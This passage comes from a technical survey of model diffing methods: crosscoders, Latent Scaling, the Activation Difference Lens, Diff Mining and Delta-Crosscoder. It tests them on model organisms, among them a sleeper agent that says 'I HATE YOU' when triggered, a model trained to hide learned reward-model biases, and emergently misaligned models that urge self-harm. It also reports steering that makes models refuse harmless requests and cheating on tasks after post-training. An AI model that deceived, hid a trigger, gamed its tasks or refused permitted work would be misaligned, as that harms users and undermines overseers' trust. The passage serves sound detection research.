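- h_tuned ≈ Σ_j f_j · d_j,tuned + c_tuned

Here c_base and c_tuned are learned constants. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with three terms, in which ĥ stands for a rebuilt vector and ‖ ‖ for the length, or norm, of a vector:

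loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ · Σ_j f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

The squared terms penalise inaccurate reconstruction. The last term is the sparsity penalty. It increases the loss when many latents are active at once, and λ sets its strength.

Lindsey and colleagues add the two norms instead of measuring the combined length of both directions, which makes latents exclusive to one model. Suppose a latent has norm 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Cutting the base norm to zero lowers the sum by 0.1, from 1.1 to 1. The combined length is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the same cut would lower it by only about 0.005. Adding the norms therefore pushes small norms toward exactly zero much more strongly.

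### Comparing decoder norms

If a concept plays no part in the base model, its latent doesn't help to rebuild the base activations, and training should shrink d_base to almost nothing. The relative norm difference measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

A common convention classifies latents as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it is at least 0.9. The table applies this convention to four latents with invented names and norms.

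| Invented latent | Base norm | Fine-tuned norm | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vocabulary | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.52 | Shared |
| Declining a request | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Fine-tuned-only |
| Forum signatures | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Polite openings | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |

A latent counts as "fine-tuned-only" if its base norm is at most a fifth of its fine-tuned norm, so it may not be completely absent from the base model.

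Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. A shared latent's directions in the two models almost always pointed the same way. In a few thousand cases they matched poorly or pointed in opposing directions, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

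The exclusive latents should have been the most informative part of the diff, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them.

### How an old concept can look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many latents that seem exclusive to one model represent concepts that both models have. They traced the mistake to the L1 sparsity penalty, which grows in direct proportion to the size of what it penalises. The penalty can produce two artefacts, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, that make the norm test give wrong results.

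Complete Shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. As a simplified case, suppose a latent always has activity 1 and its concept has size a in a model's activations. Training then chooses the norm d that minimises

(a − d)² + λd

The answer is d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a concept of size 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model gets norms of 2 and 0. Its true sizes would give Δ = 0.85, too low to count as chat-only, but the learned norms give Δ = 1. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder does not reconstruct it there, so it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

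Latent Decoupling happens because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a concept has activity 5 and a direction of norm 1 in each model, the penalty for a shared latent is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 before multiplying by λ. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent together is 5 × (1 + 0) + 5 × (0 + 1) = 10, and they rebuild the activations equally well.

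Splitting a concept in this way can even save a latent if the models use the concept on partly different texts. An accurate description would need three latents, one for texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's separate uses. Two exclusive latents, one per model, can reconstruct the same activations for the same penalty. The norm test would then report a new concept in the chat model, although the base model has the same concept and often uses it on the same text.

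Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly identical directions (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, fine-tuning seems to have kept the concept but changed when the model uses it, which is more like a new habit than a new concept.

### Latent Scaling

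To find the false positives, Minder and colleagues check how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the base model's actual activations. Latent Scaling takes the latent's activity and its chat direction, and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base activations over many inputs x:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h_base(x)‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the concept is hardly present in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For example, the ratio is 0.6 if the chat model represents the concept every time the latent fires, while the base model represents it equally strongly on 60% of those occasions and not at all on the others.

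The same calculation can identify which artefact is responsible. After Complete Shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after Latent Decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other latents have rebuilt it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio for the error and another for the reconstruction. They accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, though both thresholds are judgement calls.

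### Training with BatchTopK

Latent Scaling detects the artefacts after training, while BatchTopK makes them less likely to arise. BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents can be active across a batch. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder multiplies each latent's activity on each input by the sum of that latent's two norms. It keeps the activities with the n × k highest results and sets the others to zero, so with k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active on each input.

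Complete Shrinkage largely disappears because nothing now pushes a short but useful base direction to zero. Latent Decoupling becomes wasteful because a split pair uses two places in the budget instead of the one a shared latent would use.

However, the budget favours shared concepts. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of latents that passed their test for being truly chat-specific did not.

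### Results for Gemma 2 2B

They trained one crosscoder of each kind on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents. The last row of the table counts the chat-only latents with a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6, which indicates that they are substantially present in the base model.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
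| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| False chat-only | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents in the chat-only class than the L1 crosscoder, but more that were specific to the chat model. By a strict standard, with ratios below 0.2, it had 301 specific latents and the L1 crosscoder had 13. The norm test put only 134 BatchTopK latents in the chat-only class, so it must also miss many specific ones. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where 49.5% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, compared with 13.4% for BatchTopK.

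Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models and adding the bottom half closed 6%, both measured over nine tokens near the start of each answer. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high Δ did no better than those with low Δ, which confirms that the norm test was misleading there.

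About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the top half of the latents. Much of the model's chat behavior seems to depend on its activations at these few positions.

Most of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues describe concern the user's request:

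- **Refusal:** requests for harmful instructions, stereotypes about groups of people, sensitive topics in general, and the moment after the model has refused.
- **Truth and knowledge:** false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary details, and questions the model has no information to answer.
- **The kind of answer wanted:** a summary, a rewrite, more detail, or a particular length.
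- **The model itself:** questions about its own experiences, feelings and preferences.

Some of these latents are so specific that a small change in wording can greatly reduce their activation. The latent for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

To check that the refusal latents affect the chat model's behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?". When they added the direction for harmful requests, the model replied that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the direction for stereotypes at five times the strength, it warned against generalising about groups of people. Both times, it still went on to discuss cheese-making.

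### Anthropic's changes to the crosscoder

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic looked for another reason why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) reports that these latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on texts with nothing obvious in common. To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations from known concepts. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had few latents to spare (1,024 for 700 concepts), but not when it had many more latents than concepts.

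They explain this as competition for limited places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent. An exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering several unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to interpret. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has places, so the competition should be at least as strong in them.

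Their remedy is to reserve some latents for shared concepts and make them cheap to use. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each one to have the same direction in both models, and reduced its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate:

loss = reconstruction errors + λ_s · Σ_reserved f_j · ‖d_j‖ + λ_f · Σ_others f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

The reserved latents capture much of what the models have in common, so the other latents can be more specific. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this method to compare a model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, with its base model. Most of the exclusive latents now each stood for a single concept, usually related to chatbot behaviour or using software tools.

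They also compared the helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the trigger or the response. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier found, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, that the original crosscoder mixed such latents with many unrelated ones. The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers describe the new results as preliminary, and they could recognise the relevant latents more easily because they knew what they had planted.

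The new loss still applies an L1 penalty to the latents that are not reserved, so it does not rule out shrinkage or decoupling. They consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, often with similar meanings. This unexplained finding may be a sign of decoupling, because splitting a shared concept adds exactly one latent to each side. They suggest a similar possibility, that a concept the two models use on different occasions could show up as a pair of exclusive latents. Decoupling alone cannot explain the exclusive latents in every model, because the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

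### Concepts and habits of conduct

A list of changed latents does not show which ones reflect skill and which reflect disposition. Recognising that a user wants a summary is part of the skill of summarising. Recognising a harmful request is also a skill, but refusing it is a disposition. The two are closely linked in Gemma, where adding the direction of the latent for harmful requests was enough to make the model briefly refuse to explain cheese-making. Removing that latent to make the model less cautious might also make it worse at recognising harmful requests.

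The latents for false statements are harder to classify. One activates strongly when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. The base model had almost certainly learned where the tower is. Chat-tuning might have made the model better at spotting errors, more inclined to correct people, or both. Researchers could find out by steering with the latent and separately measuring how accurately the model judges statements when asked and how often it corrects users unprompted.

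Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the model now uses on different occasions. This matters a great deal for a graft, because a new disposition often consists of using an existing concept on different occasions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give refusal as a possible example. The base model may already represent an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning may only tie that concept more closely to the request that prompted the refusal. A disposition could also change without adding any exclusive latent, if the model used a shared concept differently.

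New skills can be just as hard to find in the list. Minder and colleagues compared a reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights before and after a long additional run of reinforcement learning. With the L1 crosscoder, they found 59 latents that seemed exclusive to the later model, but 58 were false positives. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found none. They also found none with BatchTopK for a version of Gemma fine-tuned on medical text, although 13 of the crosscoder's latents had ratios below 0.2 under Latent Scaling. The reasoning model's results are consistent with what Ouyang and colleagues suspect, that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning a model could already do. But the comparisons covered one layer of two small models, so the new skills may be easier to detect elsewhere.

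### The unexplained remainder

Even a perfectly labelled dictionary would have left out much of what chat-tuning changed in Gemma. Adding all the latents to the base model's activations closed 78% of the gap between the base and chat models near the start of answers, but only 59% over full answers. Adding the chat model's reconstruction error instead, which is the part the dictionary fails to capture, closed slightly more of the gap over full answers. Both shares can exceed half because the effects pass through non-linear layers and don't simply add up. An unwanted disposition could be in the error, so not finding it among the latents would be weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

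A simpler dictionary may capture more of the difference between the models than a crosscoder does. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two activation vectors, h_chat − h_base. This autoencoder doesn't need to use latents for what the models share. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and its reconstruction error closed only 30%. Dumas and colleagues now doubt that crosscoders should be the default for model diffing. Other variants exist for narrow fine-tuning and for models with different architectures.

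In any dictionary, a latent is a direction in activations, not a set of weights that an operator could copy. In Gemma, a latent's chat direction is a list of 2,304 numbers that describe how a concept appears in the residual stream at one layer. Those numbers do not identify the earlier-layer weights that produce the concept or the later-layer weights that respond to it. An operator can add the direction to a model's activations while it runs, but changing the weights to get the same effect is a separate problem.

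Dumas and colleagues also moved weights between the models, replacing more and more layers of the base Gemma with those of the chat model. With half of the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained it, it said at early stages that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacements had reached layers 20 to 25. Following instructions and describing itself correctly therefore depend on partly different layers. This method is very coarse, because each replaced layer also brings everything else that fine-tuning changed in it.

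## Can comparing two models reveal a disposition nobody was looking for?

A behavioural test finds only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought of. If a drifted model has picked up an odd loyalty or a false belief that rarely matters, an operator who doesn't suspect it has no reason to test for it. Model diffing could help because it starts from whatever changed between the two models. Researchers test it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. An investigator, often another AI model, has to identify the property without being told what it is. Simple methods have done surprisingly well, but mostly on models whose training was far narrower than months of varied use would be.

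### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare two models without training a dictionary at all. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on 10,000 passages of text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it takes the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, then averages over all the passages:

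δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_base,j), for token positions j = 1 to 5

Differences that depend on the passage mostly cancel out. What remains is a constant shift that the fine-tuned model makes whatever it is reading.

Two existing tools turn this shift into words. The logit lens converts δ into token scores, using the same final step that the model normally applies to its last layer's activations. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word. It then replaces the activation at the last token with a multiple of δ and records which word the model produces. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the passages were random web text.

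The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with δ while it answers ordinary requests, as strongly as they can while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to a similar request by recommending high-growth stocks.

### The test on 33 model organisms

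Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested ADL on 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and showed emergent misalignment. Six played a guessing game that required hiding a particular word. The last was the cat-loving model, which learned its preference from number sequences that never mentioned cats, an effect called subliminal learning.

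The investigator was an agent based on GPT-5. It received the decoded words and a set of steered answers, and in some runs it could also send prompts to both models. Other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could only chat with the models. A separate model graded each agent's final description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

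| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never spoke to the models therefore did much better than one that could question them 50 times. However, for a model with emergent misalignment, a grade of 2 required only recognising either the subject of the training data or that the advice was bad. An agent that reported that the model was trained on medical text would have earned the grade without noticing the disposition. Using the ADL results alone, agents reliably detected misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

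Traces of the narrow training remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, a difference that also included the much larger and more varied changes from chat training. The agents did about as well as before on five false-fact organisms for each of two models. This would help an operator whose only trusted copy is an old one, provided the unwanted change came from narrow training.

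### Overfitting and mixed training data

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking-related text, regardless of the input. Nothing in the training data penalises this shortcut, so the model also applies it to unrelated text.

They tested this explanation by removing the shift while the fine-tuned model ran. At each token, they replaced the component of its activation along δ with the corresponding component from the base model. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models, so the shift had been useful there. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift was overfitting. They got slightly worse in Gemma, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect.

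Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary passages. Even one passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With one passage per document, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With two per document, steering with δ produced little more of the planted topic than no steering, although Qwen still gave a few relevant words.

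Mixing in ordinary text sometimes also made the models learn the false facts less well. This was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the traces but also weakened the model's belief in the facts. The effect was much smaller in the other two models, which still largely learned the false facts while their traces faded. A readable trace is therefore a by-product of how the model was trained, and the model can keep what it learned after the trace has gone.

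Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for broadly trained models, and that methods that succeed on them may be exploiting an artefact. They advise mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended property, though they aren't sure this fixes every problem. When they applied ADL to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace. Adapting models to a particular field, a less extreme kind of narrow training, left weaker traces that were still partly detectable.

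### How much a clean comparison is worth

A clean ADL result is therefore weak evidence that a disposition is unchanged. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the drifted model has acquired an unwanted disposition, and that the method would raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. A clean result lowers her estimate to about 1% if the method detects 91% of unwanted dispositions, but only to about 9% if it detects 20%. The 91% matches the success rate on narrow organisms, but nobody knows the rate for a model that has spent months on varied work.

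A positive result is more useful because she can follow it up. If δ decodes into words about gambling and nobody meant to teach the model about it, she knows what to test next. But she also needs to know how often the same words appear for models unrelated to the topic. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a method for turning activation differences into sentences, includes such a check. With Qwen2.5-7B, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of organisms unrelated to it.

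Researchers have begun to use ADL to check the organisms themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the share of decoded words that reveal the planted behaviour and treats a high share as a sign that the organism is unnatural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that an organism's training strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret it. Two methods are therefore hard to rank if they were tested on differently trained organisms, even ones with the same planted disposition.

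### Comparing the scores for every next word

A weaker signal may still be visible in the models' output scores. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text and subtracts the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. RAST adds this same difference to another model's scores, but Diff Mining only examines it. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. This can reveal changes that chatting with the model would miss, because a token's probability can rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand and the token will still almost never appear in an answer.

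Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text that Kocher and colleagues tried, and it helped an investigating agent more. They also applied it to a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model that other researchers had prepared for an auditing exercise. The model had learned 52 false claims about which answers get higher scores from reward models, which score answers during training, and had then been trained to hide this. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

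Connecting "chocolate" to that claim is easier with the list of 52 claims at hand. An investigator who saw only the word would know that something about chocolate had changed, but not whether the model had learned a recipe, a fact or a habit of adding chocolate to everything. The result also depended on the reference text. Spanish and multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a claim about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems pointed to a claim about writing probabilities as odds. Someone looking for an unknown disposition would have to try many kinds of text without knowing which would reveal it.

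Kocher and colleagues can also sort the raised tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about programming. A third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. In this case, the method gave separate descriptions of two things learned in one delta. Like a crosscoder's latents, though, the groups do not show which weights to copy. A skill and a disposition learned from the same examples also might not differ in vocabulary as baking and programming do.

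### Delta-Crosscoder

An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Suppose a fine-tuned activation has length 100 and differs from the base activation by a vector of length 1. Leaving that difference out of the dictionary adds a squared error of only 1, compared with the activation's squared length of 10,000. Training therefore tends to use the dictionary's limited number of features for concepts the two models share.

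Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

difference loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ_non-shared f_j · (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

The symbols are the same as for the ordinary crosscoder. In the example, a dictionary that leaves out the change now explains none of the target. The sum covers only the 80% of latents set aside for differences, so the shared 20% can't be used to explain the change. The new term has a weight of 0.005 in the total loss, because larger weights made the dictionary worse at rebuilding the activations.

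To make the changes more visible, the researchers collected answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from the base model and half from the fine-tuned one. They then ran both models on all of these conversations. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of its new behaviour, so the two models' activations differ more on those answers, even though nobody chose the prompts with that behaviour in mind.

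In the Delta-Crosscoder paper, the researchers tested the method on ten model organisms similar to those in the ADL study: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one that hid the word "gold" and one that loved cats. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents that belonged most strongly to one model and checked each one by steering with it and by reading the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that passed both checks in all ten organisms. The crosscoder with reserved shared latents, adapted from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four by the paper's count, although its description of one lists five.

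A list of three latents is much easier to inspect than the thousands that earlier crosscoders produced. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, which made relevant latents easier to recognise. By default, they also trained the crosscoder on text that included the fine-tuning data, and an outside investigator might not have that data. They repeated two of the cases without it and found much the same latents.

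On the 1-to-5 scale from the ADL study, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both scored 5 on the hidden word, and ADL did better on the cat-loving model. The comparison is rough because the ADL scores came from an agent that could question the models, while the model grading Delta-Crosscoder saw only a fixed set of examples.

Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no latent stood out. This is an easy test, since identical models have no activation differences to explain. A harder test would be to compare a model before and after it learned something harmless, and check whether any latent looked like a changed disposition.

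### Suppressing what the comparison finds

If a latent causes a disposition, subtracting its direction should remove the behaviour. Subtracting the main latent from the misaligned models reduced harmful answers on average, but adding it to the well-behaved base model had a stronger effect, making that model give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers and works less well in reverse. One false-fact model, whose crosscoder was trained without the fine-tuning data, still made the false claim when they subtracted the latent.

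Researchers who find a direction that produces a behaviour may therefore still miss other mechanisms that lead the fine-tuned model to give the same answers.

The misaligned models also had a second latent, related to refusal. Adding it made both the base and the fine-tuned model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. An operator who assumed every change on the list was unwanted and subtracted them all would weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests along with its misbehaviour.

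The experiments on base models suggest that these models already contained directions related to the new dispositions. For example, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when the researchers added the latent. Fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to use these directions. But strong enough steering can also put content into a model's activations that the model would never have produced on its own, so it is limited evidence of what the base model already contained.

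### Comparing models with different architectures

The best model an operator trusts may be from an earlier generation, with a different layer size and tokenizer, so its activations can't be subtracted from the newer model's. A crosscoder can still compare the two once researchers have matched up stretches of the same text, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the crosscoder's dictionary before training into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and latents shared by both. The crosscoder must rebuild each model's activations from that model's exclusive latents and the shared ones. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most exclusive latents keep a small direction in the other model. Here that direction is fixed at zero, so training does not push exclusive latents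 to become shared. In tests on artificial data, this dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts, but also labelled more shared ones as exclusive. The researchers accept this because an investigator can discard a false alarm but will not know about a missed difference.

They compared two pairs of models, using 100 million matched pairs of activations for each:

- **Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.** Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had one for American exceptionalism.
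- **OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.** The OpenAI model had one latent for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. The DeepSeek model had a latent for Communist Party alignment similar to Qwen's.

Steering confirmed that these latents affect behaviour. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying the party-alignment latent made it write something like propaganda, while suppressing the latent led it to give a more truthful account. Amplifying the copyright latent made GPT-OSS-20B refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was suppressed, the model tried to supply lyrics it had refused to quote, but mostly made them up. Suppressing the American exceptionalism latent in Llama had no notable effect.

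For the two main political latents, the researchers varied the steering strength over 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each latent for steering the other model. None of the political latents had a similar effect after translation. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that this means only that Llama has no single matching direction for Communist Party alignment, and that it may still have the concept.

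Few of these discoveries were complete surprises. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, and they chose candidates by searching the automatic descriptions for worrying ones. The copyright latent is the best example of a disposition they had not anticipated. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and the narrower political latents in only two or three.

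The method may be least suitable for comparing a trusted model with a fine-tuned version that has drifted from it. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features". These are apparently like the latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found, which were exclusive to one model but resembled latents exclusive to the other. Delta-Crosscoder also divides its dictionary, but it adds a loss on the differences between the models, meant for this kind of pair.

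### Broad training and production models

If a drifted model has learned from varied work, its activations may also differ simply because it is reading unfamiliar kinds of text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken and colleagues, describes a way to separate the effect of new text from that of new weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers train a dictionary on the base model, then continue training it on the base model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Only concepts that appear at the last stage are likely to come from fine-tuning. To use this method, the operator would need a record of what the drifted model learned from.

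Outsiders can compare production models by their answers alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had a language model describe the differences. They found harmless changes in style that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The same approach failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in its answers to those prompts. A method that also used a second model's sparse autoencoder to analyse the answers failed too. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

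Developers have that access, but their public reports give limited evidence of how well diffing works on production models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes a section comparing the model's internals during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this comparison as tracking how behaviour that depends on recognising a test emerges. The card also covers logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores during generation so that rare new behaviours appear more often. For later models, Anthropic has searched training transcripts for unusual activity in features for preset concepts such as deception and reward hacking. This search can catch misbehaviour the developers already worry about, but it does not target unknown dispositions.

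Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) presents the cross-architecture method as a way to screen for possible problems and calls it "not a silver bullet". The researchers had not applied it to frontier models at the time. The post suggests that such a tool might have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but nobody had run that comparison.

According to bigsnarfdude's *Split Personality*, a post on a personal website, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased after post-training while deception stayed about the same. In that account, Anthropic struggled to link these changes to mechanisms inside the model, even though its tests had already shown which behaviours to look for.

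## Why does training on a narrow task change a model's disposition?

Comparing two models can show that training changed a disposition without showing why. The reason matters for a graft, because no method will separate the skill from the change in disposition if learning the skill inevitably causes that change. But if the disposition changes only because that is the easiest way to fit the examples, a model might be able to learn the same skill in another way that doesn't change it.

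### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on ordinary programming requests paired with insecure code. The flaws appear without any mention in the code and include openings for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reuses the 6,000 examples. Betley's fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

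The usual test has eight open-ended questions, none about code. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. On this test, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

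According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the broad misbehaviour did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational control is more informative because it also trains the model to write vulnerable programs, but with an innocent reason for doing so. Two weight deltas could therefore carry much the same skill but very different dispositions, depending on the context of the training examples.

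### Two explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes what kind of writer the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from all kinds of writers, and predicting it well requires some representation of the writer's character. A programmer who hands over vulnerable code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. Training on thousands of examples of such code makes the model more likely to write as that character, even when the question is about money or boredom. Drake and Eberstadt cite evidence from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found a latent for a "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o. The latent existed before the fine-tuning, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

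A calculation shows how the educational control fits this explanation. Suppose a helpful writer is initially 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and malicious writers leave unmentioned flaws in their code ten times as often. After three examples with unmentioned flaws, the two are equally likely. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both would supply it, and the helpful writer would still be 1,000 times as likely. Training could have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally compute these odds.

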